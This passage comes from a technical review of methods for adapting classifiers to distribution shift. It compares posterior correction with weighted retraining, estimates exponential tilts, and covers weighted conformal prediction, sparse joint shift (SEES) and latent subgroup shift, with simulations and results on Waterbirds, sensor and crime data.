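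Correction doesn't change the order of pictures that share a background. The AUC (area under the ROC curve), a common measure of ordering, is the probability that a randomly chosen cow gets a higher score than a randomly chosen camel. The densities in Cheng and colleagues' simulation imply an AUC of 0.86 within each background, in both populations, before and after correction. Over the whole target, the uncorrected classifier has an AUC of only 0.58 because it scores camels on grass above most cows on sand. Correction raises this to 0.92, entirely by improving comparisons between backgrounds.

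Correction should therefore matter little to anyone who already sets a separate threshold for each group. Asiaee and Aryan chose thresholds to give each group the same rate of positive predictions. On synthetic data, the remaining gap between the groups was 0.020 with corrected probabilities and 0.023 without.

### When retraining gives the same answer

Let f be the probability of label 1 that a retrained classifier gives at some input x. With the usual logistic loss, the weighted source loss at that input is, on average,

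−w_1(a) η(x) log f − w_0(a) (1 − η(x)) log(1 − f).

The minimum is at f = w_1(a)η(x)/r(x), which is exactly the corrected probability.

This argument assumes that the classifier can take any value at each input, independently of its values at other inputs. Real classifiers are less flexible, and they are trained on finite data, often with a penalty.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose a developer trains the classifier on the measurement alone, without the background. At a measurement of 1.5, which is equally common among cows and camels, the classifier gives "cow" a probability of 50% on either background, although the correct source probability on grass is 80%. Applying the correction to the 50% gives 5% on grass, when the correct target probability is 17%. Retraining the same kind of classifier with the true weights gives 40%, which is the right average over the two backgrounds but wrong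 for each of them.

The correction still classifies better here, with 82% accuracy against 78% for retraining, because it brings the background back into the prediction. But its probabilities are badly off. Recalibrating the source classifier separately on each background before correcting it would fix them and raise accuracy to 85%, the best possible.

Retraining can be the better choice when the model has the wrong functional form. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) considers a risk whose log-odds are −10 + 5x for x up to 0.5 and jump by 3 above that point, so no straight line fits them. Logistic regression gives priority to inputs with a probability near one half, and changing the class proportions changes which inputs those are. The paper explains that if an analyst fits a wrong model to samples with different class proportions and then corrects the intercept, each sampling ratio gives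 a different answer, even with unlimited data. Fitting with exact weights instead gives the best straight line for the population of interest.

Penalties also make the two methods give different results. Going from grass to sand changes the log-odds of a cow by −2.77 in the source and by +2.71 in the target, and the correction adds the difference, 5.48. If a penalty shrinks the source coefficient to −2, the corrected coefficient is 3.48, which is too large. A penalty on the retrained classifier shrinks its coefficient from 2.71 towards zero, making it too small. In the two-step method, the tilt may adjust somewhat to the shrinkage, because the second step uses the shrunken η.

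### What retraining costs when the model is right

Weighted training has a higher variance, as the effective sample size of 145 out of 500 in the four-cell example suggests. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) considers the same choice using 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, of which 1,042 were at war. A researcher could keep all the wars and an equal number of peaceful observations. An ordinary logistic regression on this sample then only needs log(0.9966/0.0034) ≈ 5.7 subtracted from its intercept. Alternatively, the researcher could weight each peaceful observation about 290 times as heavily as each war.

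King and Zeng report that correction is slightly more efficient than weighting if the model is right, but that weighting can do better if the functional form is wrong and the sample is large. Because wrong models are so common in social science, they prefer weighting in most cases, provided that researchers fix its standard errors and small-sample bias. They were writing about known weights that depend only on the label. Errors in estimated weights affect both methods.

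Testing the model may not show which estimator to choose, because an efficient unweighted estimator can lose its advantage over a weighted one even when the model isn't obviously wrong. *Robustness of semiparametric efficiency in nearly-true models for two-phase samples* (2017) compares the errors of the two estimators under small departures from the model, and reports the power of the best test to detect each departure. For a sample size of 10,000, it constructs a worst-case departure from a normal distribution at which the two estimators have equal mean squared errors.

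There is a way to recover the lost efficiency while still weighting. Multiplying both class weights at an input by the same positive number c(x) leaves their ratio unchanged, so a correct model still converges to the same answer. *Generalized raking and stabilized weights for regression modeling in two-phase samples* (2026) derives the best such factor for case-control studies. Write t(x) for the target probability of label 1. The same calculation for group-label weights gives

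c(x) = 1 / [w_1(a)(1 − t(x)) + w_0(a) t(x)].

In a weighted logistic regression, an example's influence on the coefficients is proportional to its weight times y − t(x). With the weights c(x)w_1(a) and c(x)w_0(a), this product is 1 − η(x) for label 1 and −η(x) for label 0, which are the residuals of the unweighted source regression. So if the logistic model is correct, retraining with the best stabilised weights amounts to posterior correction, and an analyst who trusts the model may as well correct the predictions.

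### Estimating target averages

The same choice arises when the goal is a number, such as the target prevalence, instead of a classifier. For any quantity h(x,y), Cheng and colleagues give two estimators. One is the usual weighted average over the source, with weights from the fitted tilt. The other is a regression-type estimator,

(1/n_Q) Σ_target [t(x_j) h(x_j,1) + (1 − t(x_j)) h(x_j,0)],

where t is now the corrected probability from the fitted model. The regression-type estimator uses the target inputs and fills in each missing label with probabilities. With the true weights, both estimators give the correct prevalence of cows, 0.4.

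Maity's doubly robust estimator combines them by adding the weighted average of the source residuals to the regression-type average. The residuals are the differences between h and its predicted value under the corrected probabilities. In large samples, the estimator is correct if the weights are right. It is also correct if η and the change in log-odds are right, even when the weights at some inputs are wrong by a factor common to both classes. But if the tilt gets the change in log-odds wrong, both parts of the estimator are wrong, so double robustness doesn't protect against that error.

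In Maity's simulations with 400 examples, the doubly robust estimates of prevalence generally had less bias and variance than the weighted ones. Maity also trained a classifier on Waterbirds, without the background labels, by minimising a doubly robust estimate of the loss. This failed to give the improvement that came from weighted retraining and from fitting a new classifier to the target inputs with the corrected probabilities as labels. Maity suspects the cause is the residual term, which is linear in the classifier's coefficients, so ever larger coefficients can keep lowering it.

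### Estimating AUC, and what the theory covers

Computing an AUC normally takes labels. Cheng and colleagues instead count each target input partly as a positive and partly as a negative, in proportion to its corrected probabilities. If c_i is the score of input i, the estimate is

Σ_i Σ_j t(x_i)(1 − t(x_j)) 1{c_j ≤ c_i} / [Σ_i t(x_i) · Σ_j (1 − t(x_j))],

where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The estimate depends on t being right. A model with confident but wrong probabilities will give itself a high AUC.

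Cheng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the estimates of the coefficients, both kinds of average, the AUC and points on the ROC curve have approximately normal errors that shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the combined sample size. The AUC of an estimated classifier was the hardest case because a tiny change in the coefficients can swap the order of two inputs, which makes the estimate jump instead of changing smoothly. Cheng and colleagues prefer the bootstrap to their variance formulas, which contain many estimated quantities. The bootstrap repeats the whole procedure on resampled data and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

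These theorems assume that the logistic model for η and the tilt are both correct, that the coefficients are identifiable, and that the number of coefficients stays fixed as the samples grow. They don't cover the penalised regressions on 512 image features that Cheng and colleagues used for Waterbirds.

### The simulation

At each of several sample sizes, Cheng and colleagues drew 500 pairs of source and target samples from the four-cell populations, with all four coordinates of Z. Their "Reweight" method retrains the classifier with the weights from their own fitted tilt. The table shows results for samples of 500 source and 500 target examples. Typical errors are root mean squared errors in percentage points, and the AUC is that of the true source posterior applied to the target.

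| Method | Accuracy | Typical error, prevalence | Typical error, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 84.2% | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Retrained with the same weights | 84.1% | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Unadjusted source classifier | 53.5% | 11.1 | 27.1 |
| Fitted to target labels | 85.3% | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Correcting and retraining both recover nearly all the lost accuracy, with a negligible difference between them. With 2,000 examples from each population, both reach 84.8%. The weighted estimator of prevalence is also about as accurate as the regression-type one. The methods probably perform similarly because a logistic regression with six coefficients doesn't need many examples, so most of the remaining error comes from the estimated tilt, which they all share. Retraining also has little advantage in this simulation because the logistic model for η is correct.

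The classifier fitted to target labels slightly exceeds 85.0%, the best accuracy the densities allow, presumably because the researchers tested it on the same examples they fitted it to.

Adding 1,500 unlabelled target inputs reduced the typical error of the corrected prevalence estimate from 4.3 points to 2.8. Adding 1,500 labelled source examples instead reduced it to 3.6. Unlabelled inputs are also usually much cheaper, which helps an analyst who needs the prevalence. The extra source examples helped accuracy slightly more, giving 84.6% against 84.4% with the extra target inputs.

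With 500 examples per population, the 95% bootstrap intervals for prevalence contained the true value in 93.8% of corrected runs and 1.2% of unadjusted runs.

### Waterbirds

For Waterbirds, the source was the usual training set and the target was the 6,993 validation and test images combined. The background was recorded in both sets. Cheng and colleagues' fitted tilt came close to the weights they could calculate from the target labels.

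| Cell | Estimated weight | Weight from target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Landbird on water | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The correction therefore multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by about 20 on land and divides them by about 21 on water. The next table shows the resulting classifiers. Recall is the share of waterbirds that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of its "waterbird" predictions that are right.

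| Method | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Actual AUC | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0.711 | 0.846 | 0.907 | 0.930 | 0.897 |
| Retrained with the same weights | 0.599 | 0.883 | 0.894 | 0.925 | 0.847 |
| Unadjusted source classifier | 0.575 | 0.431 | 0.738 | 0.786 | 0.932 |
| Fitted to target labels | 0.792 | 0.906 | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.945 |

The unadjusted classifier is less accurate than calling every bird a landbird, which would be right 78% of the time. Using the weights either to retrain the classifier or to correct its predictions is a large improvement.

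Correction finds about 170 more of the roughly 1,550 waterbirds than retraining does, but it also raises about 80 more false alarms. Which is better depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. The two classifiers order the images almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.930 and 0.925, so much of the difference in recall and precision may come from where the threshold of 0.5 falls. The retrained classifier labels 15% of the images "waterbird" although its probabilities average 23%, as one would expect if its penalty had pulled the probabilities towards the middle. With these weights, the 4,795 source images have an effective sample size of about 875, which is small for a regression on more than 500 features. Correction fits that regression to all the images at equal weight.

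Cheng and colleagues give no error bars for accuracy, recall or precision. The gap in accuracy is about 95 images, which is too large to be explained by the choice of target images alone. But a different training sample or random cross-validation split could change the gap, especially because the source has only 56 waterbirds on land.

Correction also wasn't best on every measure. The true prevalence of waterbirds was 0.222. The average probability from the retrained classifier was 0.230 and the weighted estimate was 0.212, both closer than the regression-type estimate from the corrected probabilities, which was 0.241. The weighted estimate had the widest interval of the three, from 0.198 to 0.260.

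The estimated AUCs can mislead anyone choosing a model without target labels. The unadjusted classifier has an estimated AUC of 0.932, with an interval of 0.929 to 0.972, but its actual AUC is 0.786. An analyst relying on these estimates would have picked it over the corrected classifier. Even for the classifier fitted to target labels, the estimate of 0.945 lies outside its own interval of 0.956 to 0.974. Bootstrap samples contain duplicate images, so copies of one image can fall on both sides of a cross-validation split and lead to too weak a penalty. That may explain why the interval lies above the estimate, and it is a reason to treat the other intervals with caution.

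Cheng and colleagues tested their method against only one weighted classifier, which used the weights from their own tilt. They therefore compared two uses of one estimated density ratio, and neither experiment included weights estimated under covariate shift or label shift. These experiments support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the method outperforms leading importance-weighting approaches. The large gain over the unadjusted classifier is evidence for the tilt. Correcting predictions tied with retraining in the simulation and did modestly better on one image data set, which is the only evidence they give for correcting instead of retraining.

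## What happens when the target inputs say little, or the tilt model is wrong?

Cheng and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy because their estimated weights were close to the true ones. Estimates can be far off for several reasons. If the tilt model is misspecified, no set of coefficients gives the true weights. If it is unidentified, several sets of coefficients reproduce the target inputs exactly, as the twin solutions do. If it is weakly identified, only one set does, but very different sets come so close that we can't reliably tell them apart with samples of ordinary size.

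Choi's experiments separate these problems by using the same fitted weights with and without posterior correction and comparing the resulting prediction sets.

### Prediction sets and coverage

A prediction set is a list of labels, or a range of values for a numerical outcome, that should contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds such sets from any fitted model. The analyst sets aside labelled calibration examples and scores each one, for example by the negative log of the probability the model gave the true label. The set for a new input contains every label whose score is no higher than roughly the 90th percentile of the calibration scores. If the new example comes from the same population, the set contains the truth at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is poor.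 This frequency is called coverage, and a poor model usually needs larger sets to reach 90%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal prediction to covariate shift by counting each calibration score in proportion to its importance weight. They tested it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, and created the shift by exponential tilting on two of the five inputs. Prediction sets designed for 90% coverage covered 82.2% of the shifted examples without weights and 90.8% with the true weights.

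When the weight depends on the label too, each candidate label has its own weight. For a grass picture in the four-cell example, "camel" has a weight of 5 and "cow" a weight of 0.25. Write V_i and w_i for the score and weight of calibration example i, and V(x,y) for the score of candidate y. The set keeps y if

[w(x,y) + Σ w_i 1{V_i ≥ V(x,y)}] / [w(x,y) + Σ w_i] > 0.1.

Choi's weighting-only method takes the scores from the unadjusted source model. The other method first applies posterior correction to the model's probabilities, then computes the scores from them. Both use the same model, weights, calibration examples and test examples, so any difference in their results comes from the correction.

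### What errors in the weights can cost

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, bounded the loss of coverage from estimated input weights. Choi applies their argument to weights that also depend on the label. If the estimated weights ŵ average 1 over the source, then

coverage ≥ 0.90 − ½ E_P|ŵ − w|.

The second term is the total-variation error, the largest difference between the estimated and true target probabilities of any event. In the four-cell example, giving camels on grass a weight of 6 instead of 5 produces a total-variation error of 0.045 after normalisation, so a 90% set still covers at least 85% of the target.

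The bound is the same with and without correction, but the actual coverage can differ greatly. Let e(x,y) be the probability that the set misses label y at input x. Moving from the estimated target distribution to the true one changes the overall miss rate by

E_P[(w − ŵ) e].

An error in the weights therefore does most harm where the set often misses.

For example, suppose 75% of target outcomes are positive but the estimated weights imply 10%, a total-variation error of 0.65. A set that misses 10% of positives and 10% of negatives still has 90% coverage. Another set might miss 91% of positives and 1% of negatives, because the correction has made positive outcomes look improbable. Its miss rate under the estimated weights would also be 0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 1% = 10%, but its miss rate in the real target would be about 69%.

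These guarantees hold on average over calibration samples, so the coverage of a single set of calibrated thresholds can be lower. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies this variation in coverage with true input weights. The variation shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of calibration examples only if E_P[w²] is finite. E_P[w²] also determines the effective sample size.

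### When the tilt is right and the inputs are informative

Choi's main experiment uses the regression from the discussion of identification, in which only the input v predicts the outcome's sign. Outcomes cluster around 1.25 and −1.25, and the other input, u, controls how widely they scatter. In the source, 22% of outcomes are positive. In the hardest target, large values of u are more common and the odds of a positive outcome are about 11 times the source odds at every input, so 75% of outcomes are positive.

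The fitted tilt has the correct form, and the target inputs identify it. Positive outcomes are more common at high values of v in the source, so when positive outcomes become more common, high values of v do too. Each of the 30 runs used 2,000 labelled source examples to fit the model, another 2,000 source examples and 5,000 target inputs to fit the tilt, and 1,500 examples for calibration.

Choi also tested a simpler two-stage estimator. It first reweights the source so that its average u matches the target's. It then estimates the share of positive outcomes as in BBSE, by comparing the model's average predicted probability in the target with its averages among positive and negative source examples. The table shows the results for sets designed for 90% coverage.

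| Weights | Coverage, weighting only | Length, weighting only | Coverage, with correction | Length, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.755 | 1.488 | – | – |
| Inputs only | 0.815 | 1.728 | – | – |
| ExTRA | 0.904 | 2.190 | 0.899 | 1.525 |
| Two-stage | 0.902 | 2.181 | 0.902 | 1.535 |
| True weights | 0.901 | 2.174 | 0.902 | 1.535 |

Weights that depend only on the inputs leave coverage well short of 90% because the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. ExTRA's weights restore coverage, and correcting the model then makes the prediction sets about 30% shorter at nearly the same coverage. The uncorrected model gives positive outcomes a low probability, so the threshold must include improbable values to cover them, which also lengthens the range around −1.25. Correction raises the probability of positive outcomes, so the sets no longer need to include such improbable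 values.

The two-stage estimator performs just as well, so the benefit doesn't depend on ExTRA. Correction helps only when there is a change to correct. In targets where the odds of a positive outcome had not changed, it didn't detectably shorten the sets. Where only the distribution of u had changed, it lowered coverage by about 0.003.

### When the inputs say little about the outcome

Choi then weakened the relation between v and the sign of the outcome, keeping the share of positive outcomes at 22% in the source and 75% in the target. A signal of 1 is the original experiment, and at a signal of 0 the inputs carry no information about the sign. The table's second column, calculated from the design, gives the lowest and highest probabilities of a positive outcome in the source. The coverage figures are for ExTRA's weights.

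| Signal | Source probability of a positive outcome | Coverage, weighting only | Coverage, with correction | Total-variation error, ExTRA | Total-variation error, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.73 | 0.904 | 0.899 | 0.046 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.904 | 0.878 | 0.106 | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.36 | 0.819 | 0.730 | 0.315 | 0.082 |
| 0 | 0.22 everywhere | 0.727 | 0.493 | 0.470 | 0.529 |

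With the true weights, coverage stayed between 0.898 and 0.905 at every signal level, so errors in the estimated weights caused the losses. The tilt is identified at every signal level above 0, but at 0.25 ExTRA estimated in 8 of the 30 runs that positive outcomes had become rarer, when they had become more than three times as common. At 0 it made this error in 15 runs. In such runs, correction lowers the predicted probability of positive outcomes, which make up three quarters of the target. This is why correction does so much worse than weighting alone.

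Maity and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes that ExTRA's objective curves downwards around the true coefficients. As the signal weakens, the objective becomes flatter in the direction that represents the change in positive outcomes, and sampling noise can move the maximum far from the true coefficients. At a signal of 0, the objective is completely flat in that direction. Choi's penalty would then select no change, but the search still fitted errors in the estimated source model and the normaliser.

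The two-stage estimator did much better at a signal of 0.25, with coverage of 0.904 from weighting and 0.874 with correction. The source model's average predicted probability differs between positive and negative outcomes by about 0.03 there, compared with 0.29 at full signal. The estimator divides by this small difference, but with 5,000 target inputs, sampling error in their average prediction changes the estimated share of positives by only about three percentage points. The data therefore still contained usable information that ExTRA failed to extract. At a signal of 0, the data contained no such information, and the two-stage estimator's coverage fell to 0.705 and 0.588.

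Coverage also depends on the strength of the penalty. At a signal of 0.5, a penalty about 50 times stronger changed coverage to 0.890 for weighting and 0.905 with correction, reversing their order. An analyst without target labels couldn't tell which penalty was better.

Estimation can also fail when the inputs are informative. In Choi's simulation with three normally distributed classes, the tilt had the right form and limits on its slopes ruled out relabelled solutions. Coverage was 0.775 without weights, 0.924 with estimated weights and 0.814 after correction. With the true weights, it was 0.903 both with and without correction. The corrected results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 between runs. The comparison doesn't show how much of the error came from the source model, the normaliser, the penalty or the search for the maximum.

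### The same problem under group-label shift

Under group-label shift, the analyst finds the two weights for grass pictures by comparing inputs with different values of η, the source probability of a cow. Let r_a and r_b be the input ratios at two values η_a and η_b. Solving the two equations gives

w_1 = [(1 − η_a) r_b − (1 − η_b) r_a] / (η_b − η_a)

w_0 = [η_b r_a − η_a r_b] / (η_b − η_a).

Both formulas divide by the difference in η, so errors grow as that difference shrinks.

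Suppose half the source's grass pictures have η = 0.79 and the other half have η = 0.81. Cows still make up 80% of the source's grass pictures, and the true weights are still 5 for camels and 0.25 for cows. The input ratios are 1.2475 and 1.1525. Because η varies, Cheng and colleagues' conditions hold on grass, so the weights are identified. The table shows how small errors affect them.

| Error | Camel weight | Cow weight | Cows among the target's grass pictures |
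|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0.25 | 17% |
| First ratio 1% too high, second 1% too low | 5.96 | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| First ratio 1% too low, second 1% too high | 4.04 | 0.49 | 33% |
| Classifier gives 0.78 and 0.82 instead of 0.79 and 0.81 | 3.10 | 0.73 | 48% |

If both ratios were 1% too high, both weights would rise by 1%. Errors in opposite directions change the weights more, and independent sampling errors often produce them. Estimating each ratio with a standard error of even 1% would take about 20,000 pictures of each kind from each population. In the wide case, with η = 0.6 and 0.9, the same 1% errors would put the share of cows between 15.5% and 17.8%. The errors in the weights are 12 to 14 times as large in the narrow case, so matching the precision of the wide case would take roughly 150 to 200 times as much data.

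A miscalibrated classifier is worse, because more target inputs don't reduce its error. In the last row of the table, the classifier is off by only one percentage point, but correction would give the pictures with a true η of 0.81 a 52% probability of showing a cow, when 82% of them show camels in the target. In the two rows with errors in the ratios, correction would still label every grass picture "camel", which is the best prediction available. Estimating the prevalence therefore requires more accurate weights than predicting labels does.

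If A is a number such as age, a correct exponential tilt can reduce the problem by using data from ages at which symptoms are informative, but it can't do so when there are only two backgrounds.

### When the tilt leaves out an interaction

To test a misspecified tilt, Choi made the change in the outcome depend on u. The odds of a positive outcome rose about 55-fold at the highest value of u and fell by the same factor at the lowest. One version of ExTRA included a coefficient for this interaction. The other multiplied the odds by the same number at every input, much as a tilt on sex and age band does if it omits their product.

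| Tilt | Coverage, weighting only | Length, weighting only | Coverage, with correction | Length, with correction | Total-variation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the interaction | 0.900 | 1.760 | 0.899 | 1.155 | 0.041 |
| Without it | 0.875 | 1.621 | 0.892 | 1.442 | 0.384 |

The misspecified tilt's total-variation error is nine times as large, and the bound guarantees coverage of only about 0.52. Actual coverage fell much less, and correction improved it. In the weak-signal experiment, the error was smaller, at 0.315, and coverage after correction was 0.730. The total-variation error therefore does not reliably predict which method will have better coverage.

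The mild loss of coverage is also an average over all inputs. A tilt without the interaction gets the odds wrong in opposite directions at high and low u, and these errors probably offset each other in the average. The effect is clearer in the length of the corrected sets, which are 25% longer without the interaction. The two-stage estimator also omits the interaction, and its results were almost the same as the misspecified ExTRA's, so a better way of fitting the same tilt wouldn't have helped.

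### Real data

Choi also compared the two methods on two real data sets, for which the true weights are unknown. The first contains 13,910 readings from chemical sensors exposed to six gases. The sensors drifted over time, so the same gas began to produce different readings, which goes beyond a change in how often each gas occurs. Choi used the first seven batches as the source and each of the last three as a target.

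Correction produced smaller sets in every batch. But in batch 9 the corrected sets covered only 74.0% of the target, compared with 91.1% for weighting alone, and in batch 10 they covered 83.0%, compared with 91.3%. Weighting alone reached the intended 90% in both batches, so good coverage from weighting is not evidence that the weights are accurate enough for correction.

The second data set records crime rates in 1,994 US communities. Choi treated each of the four census regions in turn as the target and the other three as the source. Weighting improved coverage in the West and South, although every method stayed below 90% in the South. Correction lowered coverage in the Northeast and Midwest without shortening the sets. In the West, it shortened the sets by about 2.5% at similar coverage, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

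Choi concludes that neither data set shows a consistent benefit from correction. The experiments can't show whether the tilt was misspecified, unidentified or badly estimated. They don't test group-label shift either, since both tilts used summaries of all the features instead of one recorded attribute.

### Warning signs

An analyst can use labelled source data to detect weak identification before fitting any weights. If η barely varies within a group, the weights for that group will be unreliable. For label shift, Lipton and colleagues measure how informative a classifier is by the smallest singular value of its confusion matrix. This value is 0 if the classifier can't distinguish some of the classes, and equals the smallest class share if the classifier is perfect. For the earlier hospital classifier it is 0.15, compared with 0.20 for a perfect one.

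An unstable estimate is another warning sign. In Choi's weakest settings, the estimated change switched sign between runs, and in six of the 30 runs with no signal it reached the limit Choi had set. An analyst with only one data set can check for instability by resampling the data and refitting the tilt each time. Pournaderi found that under covariate shift, a bootstrap reproduces the variation in coverage if it re-estimates the weights in each resample, but not if it keeps them fixed. Comparing results across penalties, starting points and estimators can also reveal instability. At a signal of 0.25, for example, ExTRA and the two-stage estimator would often have disagreed.

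An estimate can be stable across resamples and still be wrong. When the target inputs carry no information, a strong penalty makes the estimated tilt "no change" in every resample, even if the outcomes have changed.

The analyst can detect some misspecification from the target inputs. The tilt with the u interaction is identified, so no tilt without it can reproduce those inputs exactly, and the mismatch would be detectable with enough data. But an interaction with v can be undetectable, however many target inputs the analyst collects.

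Coverage and accuracy in the target also cannot be observed without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that an analyst can estimate the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift identify the target relation. An accuracy estimate based on a wrong tilt will therefore also be wrong.

Knowing the average error of the weights would not be enough either. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) fixes the size of the prediction set and estimates how often the set misses the true label. The weights affect this estimate only through the share of total weight on missed calibration examples, so weights with a lower mean squared error can give a worse estimate. According to the paper, there is still no check for when to trust estimated weights. Choi likewise found no rule for deciding,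 without target labels, when to apply correction.

Analysts can allow for some of the uncertainty by making prediction sets larger. Under label shift, Li and colleagues build sets that account for every weight in a confidence region, which guarantees the chosen coverage even in small samples. Wider regions give larger sets. Choi notes that a similar method for exponential tilts would also have to cover shifts that analysts can't distinguish using the inputs, and they generally can't use the inputs to determine how large those shifts are.

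A modest number of target labels would reveal a large failure. If an analyst labelled 100 random examples from batch 9 of the gas data and the corrected sets covered 74 of them, the 95% interval for coverage would run from about 65% to 83%, well below the intended 90%.

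## What can be done when groups are unrecorded or missing from the source?

Cheng and colleagues' method works only if the analyst knows which attribute shifted, has recorded it in both populations, and has source examples of every combination of attribute and label. If one of these conditions fails, the analyst can sometimes still identify the target relation, but only with additional variables or assumptions. Alternatively, the analyst can prepare for the target's worst possible mixture of groups instead of estimating the target.

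### When nobody knows which features shifted

In the sparse joint shift model of Chen and colleagues, up to m features shift with the label, and the analyst doesn't know which ones. Not knowing can matter even when only one feature has shifted.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are sick. Fever and cough each occur in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, independently among patients with the same status. At another hospital, 39% of patients have both symptoms, compared with 34% at the first. Fever may be a more reliable sign there, occurring in 96% of the sick and 4% of the healthy, while cough is unchanged, or cough may differ in this way while fever is unchanged. Both explanations give the same frequency for every combination of symptoms. But a patient with a fever and no cough has an 86% probability of being sick if fever is the more reliable sign, and only 14% if cough is.

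If the analyst knew that only fever could have changed, cough would be the unchanged feature Z and would determine the weights. Without that knowledge, the analyst needs another feature, such as a blood marker that distinguishes the sick from the healthy in the same way at both hospitals. Most patients with a fever and no cough would have the marker levels of sick people if fever changed, and those of healthy people if cough changed.

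Tasche's proof of identification explains why this works in general. Suppose the shift could be explained by changes in either the features in a set I or those in a set J. A shift that satisfies the assumption for one set also satisfies it for every set that contains it, so both explanations are group-label shifts with A = I ∪ J. They must therefore agree if the features outside I ∪ J still distinguish the classes at every value of A. Chen and colleagues express this condition as linear independence, meaning that for each value of A, no class's source density over the remaining features is a linear combination of the other classes' densities. Since the analyst doesn't know J in advance, the condition has to hold for every J with up to m features.

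The shift must therefore be sparse enough that I and J together can't include every feature. If fever and cough are the only features, I and J can include both even when m = 1.

### How SEES searches for the shifted features

Chen and colleagues' method, SEES, looks for weights that depend on the label and a few features, and that make the source inputs match the target inputs. The version for continuous features, SEES-c, writes each weight as a sum of fixed functions chosen by the analyst:

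w(x,y) = Σ_k a_{k,y} φ_k(x,y), with every a_{k,y} ≥ 0.

Like ExTRA, it maximises the average over the target inputs of log Σ_y P(y | x) w(x,y), while keeping the average source weight at 1. A penalty tends to set all of a feature's coefficients to zero together, which removes that feature from the weights. Chen and colleagues' printed formula adds this penalty to the objective, which would reward large coefficients, so the analyst should subtract it. The weights are linear in the coefficients, so the corrected problem has no local maxima below the global one, unlike the fit of an exponential tilt.

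Chen and colleagues suggest the features themselves as a simple choice for the functions φ_k. If the functions don't include a constant, the weights generally can't represent plain label shift, or even no shift.

SEES-d, the version for discrete features, tries every set of m features. For each set, it fits one weight per combination of label and feature values, using least squares to match the target frequencies in a series of tables as closely as possible. Each table cross-tabulates 2m features with an existing classifier's predictions. SEES-d then chooses the set with the smallest total mismatch. With 20 features, m = 1 gives 20 candidate sets with 19 tables each, while m = 3 gives 1,140 sets with 680 tables each.

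The classifier's predictions can reveal a shift that individual features don't show. In the COVID-19 simulation, the age distribution stayed the same but most of the other features changed in frequency, so comparing features one at a time would have drawn attention to the wrong ones. Suppose a classifier flags 70% of people who test positive and 10% of those who test negative, at any age. If the share of positive tests rises from 40% in both age groups to 50% among the young and 80% among the old, the flagged share rises from 34% in both groups to 40% among the young and 58% among the old. Weights that depended only on the label would give both groups the same flagged share.

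SEES-d correctly picked out age. It estimated that the model's accuracy would change by 16.7 percentage points, close to the true change of 15.5. BBSE, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3 points, and KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, estimated 1.6.

Chen and colleagues also tested SEES with a tree-based model on real shifts between US states and between years. The table gives the typical error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

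| Data set | Source and target differ in | SEES-c | SEES-d | BBSE | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | State | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | State | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | Year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

They highlight an error reduction of up to 66%, but that figure compares SEES-c with KLIEP on the insurance data. Compared with the better existing method on each data set, SEES-c reduced the error by 44%, 37% and 19%. SEES-d was slightly worse than BBSE on the insurance data. In simulations, the error often grew as more features shifted, and both versions were slightly worse than BBSE when the shift was pure label shift.

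These results support using SEES to estimate accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that it finds the right features in real data, where nobody knows which features shifted. Tasche objects that a closer match to the target inputs doesn't make one set of features more plausible than another, since assuming covariate shift would always give a perfect match. He also points out that SEES-d matches different tables for different candidate sets. If none of the sets satisfies the assumption exactly, their mismatches aren't comparable and the search may miss the best set.

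Tasche suggests searching only the sets that leave out a single feature. With d features there are d of these sets, and any sparse joint shift with m below d satisfies the assumption for at least one of them. The search then takes much less computation, but the answer is no longer guaranteed to be unique, because any two of these sets together include every feature. When d = 2, for example, the sets are fever alone and cough alone, and both fit the second hospital's data perfectly.

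### When nobody recorded the group

The group that shifted may not be recorded in the features. For example, patients' working conditions could affect their symptoms, test results and risk of disease without appearing in any record. In *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2023), Alabdulmohsin and colleagues assume a subpopulation shift in which the group, U, is hidden, so the analyst can't compute any group's weight directly.

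One solution needs two more variables in the source data, but not in the target data. The first is a concept C, through which the features affect the label. For example, a radiologist's description of an X-ray could connect the image to the diagnosis. The second is a proxy W, which depends on the hidden group but is independent of the features, concept and label once the group is known. For example, a patient's postcode could be a proxy for working conditions.

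Consider source patients with the same concept value c. Among them, the features, label and proxy are related only through the hidden group. Let M be the table of joint probabilities of W and X for these patients, and let M₁ be the part of it that comes from patients with label 1. If V contains the distribution of the proxy in each hidden group, S the group shares and B the distribution of the features in each group, then

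M = V S Bᵀ and M₁ = V S Λ Bᵀ,

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of the label probabilities P(Y=1 | u, c). When the matrices are invertible, it follows that

M₁M⁻¹ = V Λ V⁻¹.

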